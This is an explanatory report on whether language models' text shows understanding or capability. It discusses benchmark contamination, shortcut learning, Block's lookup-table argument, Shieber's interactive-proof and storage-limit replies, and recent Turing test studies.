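# Is producing text evidence of understanding, and what would be evidence of capability?

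## What is being asked

A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Current models hold conversations, take exams and write working software, and their replies read much like those of a person who knows the subject. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the replies show. Some see signs of understanding, others see a skilled recombination of what people have written, and others think the useful question is what a model can reliably do.

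A single correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story from child psychology. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and while he is away somebody moves it to a green one. Where does Maxi think it is? Suppose a model correctly answers "in the blue cupboard". It may have kept track of what Maxi believes separately from where the chocolate is. It may have met the same story, with its answer, during training. It may have used a shortcut, a feature of the question that gives the answer away without the skill (perhaps the first place named in such stories is usually correct). Or it may have guessed, which succeeds half the time with two cupboards.

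Tests of real models have found both of the problems that philosophers describe, recall and shortcuts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the testers had changed. *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (Trott, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of inference by using a shortcut. Certain words in the questions happened to go with certain answers, and when researchers removed those cues, BERT's score fell to chance.

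### How a language model produces text

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe roughly how a language model produces text. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, P(token *i* | token 1, …, token *i* − 1). Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The computation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the error between the prediction and the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over as much as trillions of words. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and takes the longer text as its new input.

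Most current models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on other tokens when processing each one. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class".

Training on this kind of prediction, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it on example prompts paired with good responses, and adjust it again using people's rankings of its answers. The chatbot the public uses is the result of all these stages.

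Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. Training also has later stages, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. For example, a network trained on the records of thousands of chess games can lower its error by storing common sequences of moves. It can also do so by tracking where the pieces stand, which helps in positions that no record contains. The training goal is the same in both cases and does not determine which method the network learns.

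The argument works equally well against enthusiasts, because a low prediction error does not show that a network tracks the board. Recall alone cannot explain models' success either, since they have a limited capacity to memorise and, as Millière and Buckner point out, they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. We can only find out how much of a given success comes from each method by studying the trained model.

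### Three questions that people run together

We can ask three separate questions about a system: does it understand the subject, can it do the task, and will it do the task again? People often confuse these in everyday talk because the answers tend to go together in humans. Somebody who understands long division can usually do it, today and tomorrow. For machines, the answers can differ. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably, but few people would say it understands multiplication.

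The difference between whether a model can do a task and whether it will do it again is easier to measure. Kelly and colleagues sorted 544 short questions into 136 families of four, each testing one elementary skill with altered names, wording or pictures, and ran every question six times on each model. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, those five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the stricter measure. Yet each of these models solved at least one question in practically every family, so they had the skill, at least for some version of the task, but did not always apply it.

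Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so these figures do not measure how often models fail on ordinary requests. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools.

"Understanding" is the hardest of the words to define. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. It follows that understanding comes in degrees and concerns some particular thing, so a system may understand English grammar but not grief. One well-known way to make "seeing" more definite, which they take from the philosopher James Woodward, is to treat it as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In this report, understanding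 means grasping how the parts of a subject connect, so that one can handle new cases.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the question with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Two scientists who accept these facts can still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. One who thinks understanding consists in test performance will choose LOOK-UP. The other, who treats the score as an indirect sign of something internal, will choose EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

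If the requested time is missing from the table, however, LOOK-UP gives no answer, while EQUATION still gives a prediction. So someone who cares only about behaviour can still prefer EQUATION, provided the test includes cases that aren't in the table. Chen and colleagues call an account of understanding "ability-based" if it defines understanding by what a system can do, and "model-based" if it defines understanding by the system's internal representations and procedures. On a model-based account, no score, however high, can amount to understanding, though it may be good evidence of it.

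Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, but as Trott argues, one can study a machine's language understanding without settling whether the machine is conscious.

### Capability, performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a given test, while a capability is something it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, noted that hardly anyone had examined the notion of capability, although regulators and companies were already building a field around measuring it.

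Later technical papers have tried to define capability exactly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the probability that a model solves a given task. The task is within the model's capability if this probability is above a threshold for reliable success, δ, and out of reach if it is near zero. The model occasionally succeeds on tasks in between, but a single success may be a lucky guess. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a failure on one item is also weak evidence, since it may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer. It therefore defines capability as a consistent pattern across many similar items. Neither definition specifies the value of the threshold or which items count as similar. Those choices depend on the purpose, since a success rate that is fine for drafting emails may be too low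 for dispensing drugs.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Competence is the underlying knowledge or skill, which performance may reveal or hide. A child who knows that people can have false beliefs may still fail the question about Maxi because she does not follow its wording. A base model may fail it because it cannot reply in the required format, even though, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, it gives the right cupboard a higher probability. Success can also mislead, so Millière and Buckner regard performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further facts may overturn.

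### When the test has leaked

The most familiar of those further facts is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by using the answer key. The examiner's position is worse with a language model, because outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data.

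Angulo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any way that information about the answers can inflate a score without the capability the score is supposed to measure. The questions themselves may leak, or the documents they were based on, or news of an event the model was supposed to forecast. A model may know a type of puzzle so well that it can solve a new instance without the intended reasoning. It may also find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. Keeping the questions private prevents only the first kind of leak.

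*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measures how many benchmark questions have duplicates in the training data of the model Olmo 3. The researchers could search this data because the model's developers publish it. They looked for exact duplicates, which repeat a test question word for word, and semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but pose essentially the same problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The search covered all of the later-stage training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share for CodeForces is probably higher. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than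 6.5% of the duplicates.

Training a model on duplicates of some test questions can also raise its score on the others. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When duplicates were as rare as in real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain on the other half was still 10 to 11 points. The improvement mostly did not carry over to related tests. For MuSR, this finding is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the comparison test from the start, so a real but modest gain in skill might not have shown up there.

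For models with secret training data, the evidence of contamination is less direct. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked commercial models to supply it. Some models could, and they had very likely seen the questions, since knowing a subject does not reveal which wrong answer an examiner wrote. The paper concludes that many high scores may be free of contamination, but outsiders can rarely confirm this, so a score is weaker evidence of capability than it seems.

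Live conversation, as in the Turing test, avoids part of the problem because the examiner makes up the questions on the spot. In the game Turing first described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the interrogator chats on a split screen with one person and one machine and then says which is the person. A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. The details of the test matter a good deal. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin,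 Kaber and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to Turing's instructions, and only one of its participants mistook the model for the human.

### How much a correct answer is worth

A passed test supports the claim that a model has a skill to the extent that the model would be unlikely to pass without it. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

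In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has a certain skill. The model then passes a test whose questions have leaked. It would pass with probability 0.9 if it had the skill, and with probability 0.8 by recall if it didn't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability that the model has the skill to only 0.53. If the model instead passes a test made of fresh questions, where the two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, the ratio is 8.5 and the probability rises to about 0.89. The fresh test is slightly harder for a model with the skill, but passing it is much stronger evidence because a model without the skill would seldom pass.

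The conclusion depends mostly on the 0.1. A tester who writes new questions on an old template may wrongly think this number is low. Adding more questions from the leaked test does not help much either, because the same leak explains all the passes.

A probability of 0.89 still leaves about one chance in nine that the model lacks the skill. Proof would require an observation that could not occur if the hypothesis were false. No finite list of correct answers meets that standard, because a large enough lookup table could contain them all. Evidence also leaves room for honest disagreement, because people can start from different probabilities. A sceptic who started at 0.1 and accepted every number in the example would reach 0.49 after the fresh test.

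In practice people also disagree about what the hypothesis is and about which observations bear on it. Six views are common:

- How a system produces its answers matters as well as what they are, because one can imagine, as the philosopher Ned Block did, a machine that converses sensibly by finding stored replies.
- Enough sensible conversation is evidence of intelligence, a view that goes back to Turing, who wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with one that a trial could answer.
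- Text alone cannot give meaning, since words have to connect with something outside language.
- The best evidence is inside the model, where researchers can look for information with probes (small classifiers trained to read it from the network's internal activity) and check whether the model uses it.
- Controlled tests of behaviour are enough, if the experimenters use new material and rule out the simpler explanations.
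- Capability needs no verdict on understanding: one can measure what a system reliably does, and act on the result, while the philosophical question stays open.

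## The view that how an answer is produced matters

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) is the best-known defence of the view that how an answer is produced matters as well as what it says. Block uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. On Block's view, two systems could respond in the same way in every actual and possible situation, and yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

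Block argues against behaviourists, who hold that intelligence consists in behaving in certain ways, or being able to. He spends the opening of the paper improving their definition, so that his counterexample will work against the best version of it.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest version of behaviourism defines an intelligent system as one that passes the Turing test. Under this definition the test can't be wrong, so a machine that failed could not have been intelligent but unlucky. A behaviourist can fix this by defining intelligence as a disposition, or standing tendency, to pass the test. The test can then give the wrong result, because a system with the disposition might fail once and a system without it might pass by accident.

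Human judges may still reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical, or be fooled by a simple trick, as some people were in the 1960s by ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He doubts that anyone could say which replies are "sensible" without relying on the notion of intelligence, but he grants the behaviourist that it is possible for the sake of argument. Intelligence then becomes the disposition to produce a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because this includes remarks that the interrogator never happened to make, the definition no longer depends on anyone thinking of clever questions.

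Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism, which Block considers decisive for states such as pain and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do depends on their other mental states: someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for one if she thinks it is axle grease. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and we can also imagine actors who show pain they don't feel. The third objection is that a paralysed person can be in pain without any tendency to wince.

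Block thinks these objections are only partly effective against a definition of intelligence, because they show only that a system can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, perhaps because it is paralysed or believes that seeming clever is not in its interest. So he replaces "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For a capacity, the conditionals also include the system's internal state, as in "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". The paralysed person and the person hiding their intelligence both keep the capacity to answer sensibly, since they would do so if their muscles or motives were different.

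None of the three objections refutes the other half of the definition, that anything with the capacity is intelligent. To be a counterexample, a perfect actor would have to lack intelligence yet fake it flawlessly whatever anyone asked, and it is hard to see how she could. Nor does any mixture of beliefs and desires seem able to produce sensible answers to everything unless it includes intelligence. Block therefore offers a new kind of counterexample, a machine with no mental states at all.

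### The machine that looks everything up

A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of series of sentences someone could type in that time is finite, though enormous. Some of these series read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly. Block imagines a very large and clever team of programmers who write out all of these conversations, using their own judgement about what counts as sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as his Aunt Bertha would.

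The finished machine needs very little programming. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply for each thing the interrogator could say at each point.

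McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, illustrates the tree with small talk about the weather, and a few extra lines turn his example into a complete toy machine. Suppose the interrogator can open with only two remarks and can follow either of them with only two more. The programmers then need six replies:

| First remark | Second remark | Stored reply |
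|---|---|---|
| It's so sunny today | (none yet) | Gee, the forecast was for rain. |
| It's so sunny today | Yes, I lied | So the forecast was right after all. |
| It's so sunny today | What did I say about the weather? | That it was sunny. |
| Looks like rain | (none yet) | My garden can use it! |
| Looks like rain | Yes, I lied | Then I'd better find the hose. |
| Looks like rain | What did I say about the weather? | That it looked like rain. |

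The machine gives two different replies to "Yes, I lied", and each suits its conversation. It also appears to remember what the interrogator said earlier, although it has only followed a different branch. Because an interrogator might give her name and ask for it back half an hour later, the programmers have to write a separate branch for every name she could give. Adding a third round of remarks to the toy version would take eight more replies, and the full table for an hour of English would not fit in the known universe.

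Such a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything within the hour, so the repaired definition counts it as intelligent. Block finds this absurd, because the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and whatever intelligence appears in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that "the capacity to emit sensible responses is not sufficient for intelligence". He doesn't consider the time limit a problem, because the programmers could prepare for any longer test in the same way. People have limits too, since no human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

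If sensible conversation were sufficient for intelligence, it could never occur without intelligence, so a single imaginable counterexample refutes the claim. Conversation can still be evidence of intelligence, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though a theatre can make smoke without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats Block's machine as an objection to the test as a logically sufficient condition, and distinguishes this from the use of conversation as evidence. Block himself accepts that we normally find out whether something is intelligent by looking at what it can do. In a forum comment signed NedBlock (2010), he agreed that nobody could build the machine, but said this was fine because his point was conceptual. He has shown that sensible conversation without intelligence is possible, but the strength of conversation as evidence, as measured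 by the likelihood ratio, depends on how probable that is.

### Programmed machines, chess and Martians

Block denies that the argument rules out intelligence in every machine whose program was designed by people. Engineers might one day give a machine general methods of learning and problem solving, and whatever it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did much to produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

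A critic might also complain that Block is changing the meaning of "intelligent", since we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. He answers with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then the second's reply against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose the other, a remarkable result for someone who may hardly know how to play. Once we learn his method, we stop treating the result as a sign of talent, and we don't need a new meaning of "intelligent" to do so. The ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead, to the degree that it "merely echoes" somebody else's intelligence.

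In a footnote, though, Block says his machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary sort, not because it echoes its programmers. He thinks the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. His considered view is that the problem is how little the machine does to produce its replies, although his remark about the toaster suggests that the problem is where they came from.

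That view might look like prejudice against minds unlike ours. To show that it isn't, Block imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing and does not require any particular kind, so on Block's account it is no objection to a language model that it works differently from a brain. (John Searle's Chinese room, an argument from about the same time, goes further and tries to exclude every program.)

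### Does the fault lie in what the machine says?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour and has nothing to do with its internal processes. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he says we reach this verdict because the machine can reproduce only the answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have replied stupidly. The interrogator gets the wrong impression only because he doesn't know enough about the machine's linguistic capacities. Ben-Yami therefore thinks the example supports a form of behaviourism.

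The trouble with this objection is that "it can reproduce only stored answers" describes how the machine produces its answers, not what it says. Suppose a person thinks up the same replies as she goes along. During the hour, she and the machine would answer every possible remark equally well, so we couldn't tell them apart by any actual or possible response. They differ in that the machine's answers existed beforehand. The point about stupid answers doesn't help, because it concerns what would happen if someone changed the machine's contents, and a person would also talk nonsense if someone altered enough of her brain. In the case of the cosmic accident, nobody gave the machine any answers, so the objection can only be that it looks them up.

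Ben-Yami could reply that the person can go on talking after the hour and the machine can't, but Block would then imagine a larger table. The objection therefore fails against Block's conclusion, but it suggests how to test real systems. If a reply is poor evidence because it existed beforehand, an examiner can ask for things that nobody could have prepared. This method would fail only against a table that covers everything, and nobody has such a table.

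McDermott questions Block's claim that the table is unintelligent. Suppose there were a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind that was as intelligent as she is. Software engineers routinely make programs faster by replacing a repeated step with a longer list of simple ones. McDermott shows that a series of such changes, none of which affects what the program says, would eventually turn the model into a lookup table. He asks at what point the model would have stopped being intelligent.

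This makes Block's verdict look less obvious than he supposed, but it does not come close to showing that the table thinks. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change makes the difference. Ben-Yami makes this point about a different puzzle, noting that no single day ends a childhood. A defender of Block can also say that filling in the table means working out what the model would reply in every possible conversation, so any thinking happened before the test began.

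### How far a language model resembles the machine

Philosophers often call Block's machine "Blockhead". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating it as the null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. Some evidence supports the comparison. Neural networks can learn the labels of millions of items even when researchers assign those labels at random, which requires memorization because there is no rule to discover. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* documented cases in which the company's models reproduced long passages of the newspaper's articles word for word.

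But a language model has nothing like the machine's store of replies. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is nearly thirty tokens for every weight, too many for the model to store all the text word for word, let alone a reply to every possible conversation. Millière and Buckner argue that when a language model isn't repeating text from its training, it blends patterns from it.

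A model without a complete table might still depend on memory much of the time. It could store fragments and templates and join them by simple rules, choosing among them partly at random. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether this kind of look-up explains everything that models do, or whether they sometimes use internal representations. These are states that carry information about something and help the system respond to it reliably. For example, someone who has memorised the multiplication table only up to 12 × 12 needs a method to work out 13 × 12. Yetman argues that representations do drive some of what models do, but leaves open whether having them amounts to understanding. Block's phrase "to the degree" is helpful here, since the same model may recite one answer and work out the next. It therefore makes more sense to ask Block's question about a language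 model's particular abilities than about the whole system.

Even if a model clearly isn't looking answers up, Block's argument does not imply that it is intelligent. He says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more about it. He didn't need to for his purpose, just as we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one. He also describes a machine that stores no replies but works out the movements of every particle in your body, and so types whatever you would have typed. He suspects that this machine isn't intelligent either, though he says his case for this is incomplete. He doubts that the unintelligent machines that could pass the Turing test have any interesting kind of processing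 in common. Someone who wants to use psychologism to judge a language model therefore needs an account of what the missing richness is, which Block does not provide.

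## The view that enough sensible conversation is evidence

People can't look into one another's minds, so they judge each other by what they say and do. Turing thought machines should be judged the same way. A critic who says that the only way to know whether a machine thinks is to be that machine would have to say the same about other people, and would then have no reason to believe that anybody else thinks. Turing says we usually avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

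Turing thought a machine should have to do more than manage a greeting to benefit from the convention. He compares his game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each follow-up question depends on the previous answer, so a pupil who had only prepared a speech about the poem would soon struggle to answer.

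The idea that answers to such questioning are hard to fake is much older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held in the seventeenth century that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever was said in its presence. Daniel Dennett, one of the Turing test's best-known defenders, suggests in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) that Turing may have borrowed the test from Descartes.

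In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett defends the Turing test by comparing it with an imaginary test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a place that offers all of them will almost always have much else. Similarly, a machine that copes with any question an examiner thinks of very probably has many abilities that the examiner did not check. Dennett admits that a small town could pass by hiring some musicians and athletes and renting a cheap Rembrandt. This is a bigger problem for the Turing test, because it is famous and developers can prepare a system specifically for it.

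### Beliefs as a way of predicting

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that behaviour is more than evidence of belief. In their view, to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour people can predict well by attributing beliefs to it. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. One works out what a rational system in that position ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can predict, without knowing anything about its code, that it will move its queen out of danger. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a blog review of Dennett's essays, emphasises that this method is empirical, since the system may not do what the attribution predicts.

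This doesn't mean that everything has beliefs. Dennett points out that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we could already predict that it would stay there. A language model is a more serious candidate. If it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it should answer correctly when the question is reworded, and choose Paris when asked to plan a visit to the French parliament. If it answers correctly only when the question has one familiar wording, attributing the belief to it leads to bad predictions, and an interpretationist has little reason to do so.

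In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) explains the disagreement over the Turing test with two comparisons. Sceptics treat intelligence like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so somebody can cough and stay in bed without being ill. Supporters treat it like fluency in Italian. If somebody has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that they are only faking fluency to win a scholarship.

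Block's lookup-table machine is awkward for interpretationists, because attributing beliefs to the machine would predict its replies as well as attributing beliefs to a person predicts theirs. Interpretationists can accept that the machine has beliefs, add a condition about how a believer works internally (which concedes much of Block's point), or deny that such a machine could exist. Shieber's reply to Block develops the last option, although it doesn't depend on interpretationism.

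### Proof by repeated questioning

Shieber grants that the machine is logically possible, so passing the test cannot logically prove intelligence. The philosopher James Moor had suggested in 1976 that a pass was still good inductive evidence. Douglas Stalker replied that the machine's success was better explained by its following a particular program. Shieber doubts that this kind of argument can settle the dispute with Block, since it is hard to say, without assuming the answer, whether "it is intelligent" or "it is looking up its replies" better explains a pass. He instead proposes a standard from computer science.

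In an interactive proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true by answering questions he cannot predict. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the structures differ, he can work out the answer. If they are the same, he can only guess, because the drawing could have come from either network. His chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1/2^*k*, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. This does not give Victoria a logical proof, but she can make the risk of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

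A Turing test has to establish a general capacity. Shieber uses the example of a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If someone throws a hundred darts at random and 75 land in the red, the region probably covers more than half of the board. The board stands for every series of remarks an examiner could make, and the red region stands for the ones the machine would answer sensibly.

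Shieber says, for the sake of argument, that a machine has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than 1/2 of all possible series. (Requiring all of them would be unfair, because people sometimes reply badly too.) The examiner draws *k* series at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly to more than 3/4 of them. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that a machine without the capacity will pass:

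P(pass, given no general capacity) < e^(−*k*/16)

The limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests, about 7 in 10^9 for 300, and about 7 in 10^28 for 1,000. In general, if *l* is the fraction that defines the capacity and *s* is the pass mark, the exponent is −*k*(*s* − *l*)²/(2(1 − *l*)). Someone who thinks half is too lenient could choose 80% for the capacity and 90% for the pass mark. The exponent would then be −*k*/40, so the examiner would need two and a half times as many tests for the same confidence.

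These numbers go in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and they make the ratio so large that even a determined sceptic would have to change their mind about the capacity.

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws the series independently, with every series equally likely. Other people must also trust that the examiner did this, because the transcript alone doesn't show whether the questions were random or the examiner kept to subjects the machine handles well, a trick Shieber calls the "cooked demo".

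### Why a complete table would run out

Random questioning rules out luck, but not Block's machine, which has the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour. Shieber's second step concerns the space that machine would need. The random sample shows that it could also have handled a large share of the conversations that never took place, so it would have to store those as well as the ones in the actual test, and their number grows exponentially with length.

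Shieber uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. Each additional word therefore multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 2^5, or 32. Even if every stored reply took only one bit, a table with *S* bits of storage could cover conversations up to about log₂ *S* bits long.

To find the largest possible *S*, Shieber assumes that the smallest region that can store a bit is about 10^−35 metres across, which allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664, so a table as large as the universe would cover roughly 130 words. At 200 words a minute, that is about 40 seconds of talk.

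Mistakes about physics hardly matter, because the length of conversation the table can cover depends on the logarithm of the number of bits it can store. If the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the table would still cover only about four minutes. More recent physics suggests a much lower limit of about 10^120 bits, which would shorten the conversation to about 24 seconds.

A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also accounts for the time the machine needs to fetch a reply. With updated figures, the earlier method gives a limit of about 37 seconds. But during a 37-second conversation, light can reach the interrogator only from parts of the machine within 37 light-seconds. A machine of that size holds less, so it can support only a shorter conversation, which reduces its useful size again. The limit settles at about 27 seconds and no longer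 depends on the age of the universe. A table the size of the Earth would last about 25 seconds, and one with a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six.

The same calculation works for a language model. A model with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits of storage, and log₂(1.6 × 10^13) is about 44. If the model used all of its storage as a table of replies, it could cover about 44 bits of conversation, or nine words. Any model of this size that converses sensibly for longer, on unpredictable subjects, must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

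### What the proof leaves open

The nine-word limit applies only to an exhaustive table, with a separate entry for every conversation. A program needs far less space if it gives the same reply to many different remarks, or fills in a template with words the user has just typed. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a compact program that combines recalled passages with shortcuts, which is what the more careful sceptics suspect language models are.

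Random questioning would expose a poor mixture, which would soon reply with nonsense, but a good one might pass. A machine that would fail in a fifth of all possible conversations will almost always pass a long series of random tests with a pass mark of 3/4, even if that fifth includes every conversation that needs careful reasoning, so an examiner who cares about reasoning has to test it separately.

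Shieber's argument also needs the premise that anything with the general capacity and a reasonably small store is intelligent. He does not try to prove this, and says that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed where Block's fails. For instance, Block's machine that simulates your body does not rely on a table that could run out. Block had similar doubts about a robot that works from a description of your psychology, though Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said this claim went too far.

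Still, Shieber has changed what a sceptic needs to show. The sceptic now has to describe a compact way for a machine to produce its replies without understanding, and give some reason to think that a real system works like that. It's no longer enough to point out that a machine could in principle have stored all its replies.

### What happened when people ran the test

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, is a very small conversational program. It searches the user's message for patterns and prints a reply from a template. If someone types that she is unhappy about her mother, a rule can match the word "mother" and print a request to hear more about her family. The role of psychotherapist suits this method because therapists often turn a remark into a question and need not know much about its subject.

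The Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its main prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that simple lines of questioning easily exposed the programs that entered in the 1990s.

In a study first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators had up to five minutes before they had to say which witness was the person and which was the machine. All the language models played some games with a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and gave them some background such as recent news. In other games, two of the models also received instructions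 to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | does not use prompts | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it over the real person significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The students picked LLaMa 45% of the time, and the Prolific participants picked it 65% of the time.

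The experiment includes ELIZA because a machine could score 50% without being a good imitator. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) points out that the interrogators may be credulous, and they may also be guessing at random. They usually recognised ELIZA, so they were paying some attention. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, so a score in the twenties is hardly a sign of ability.

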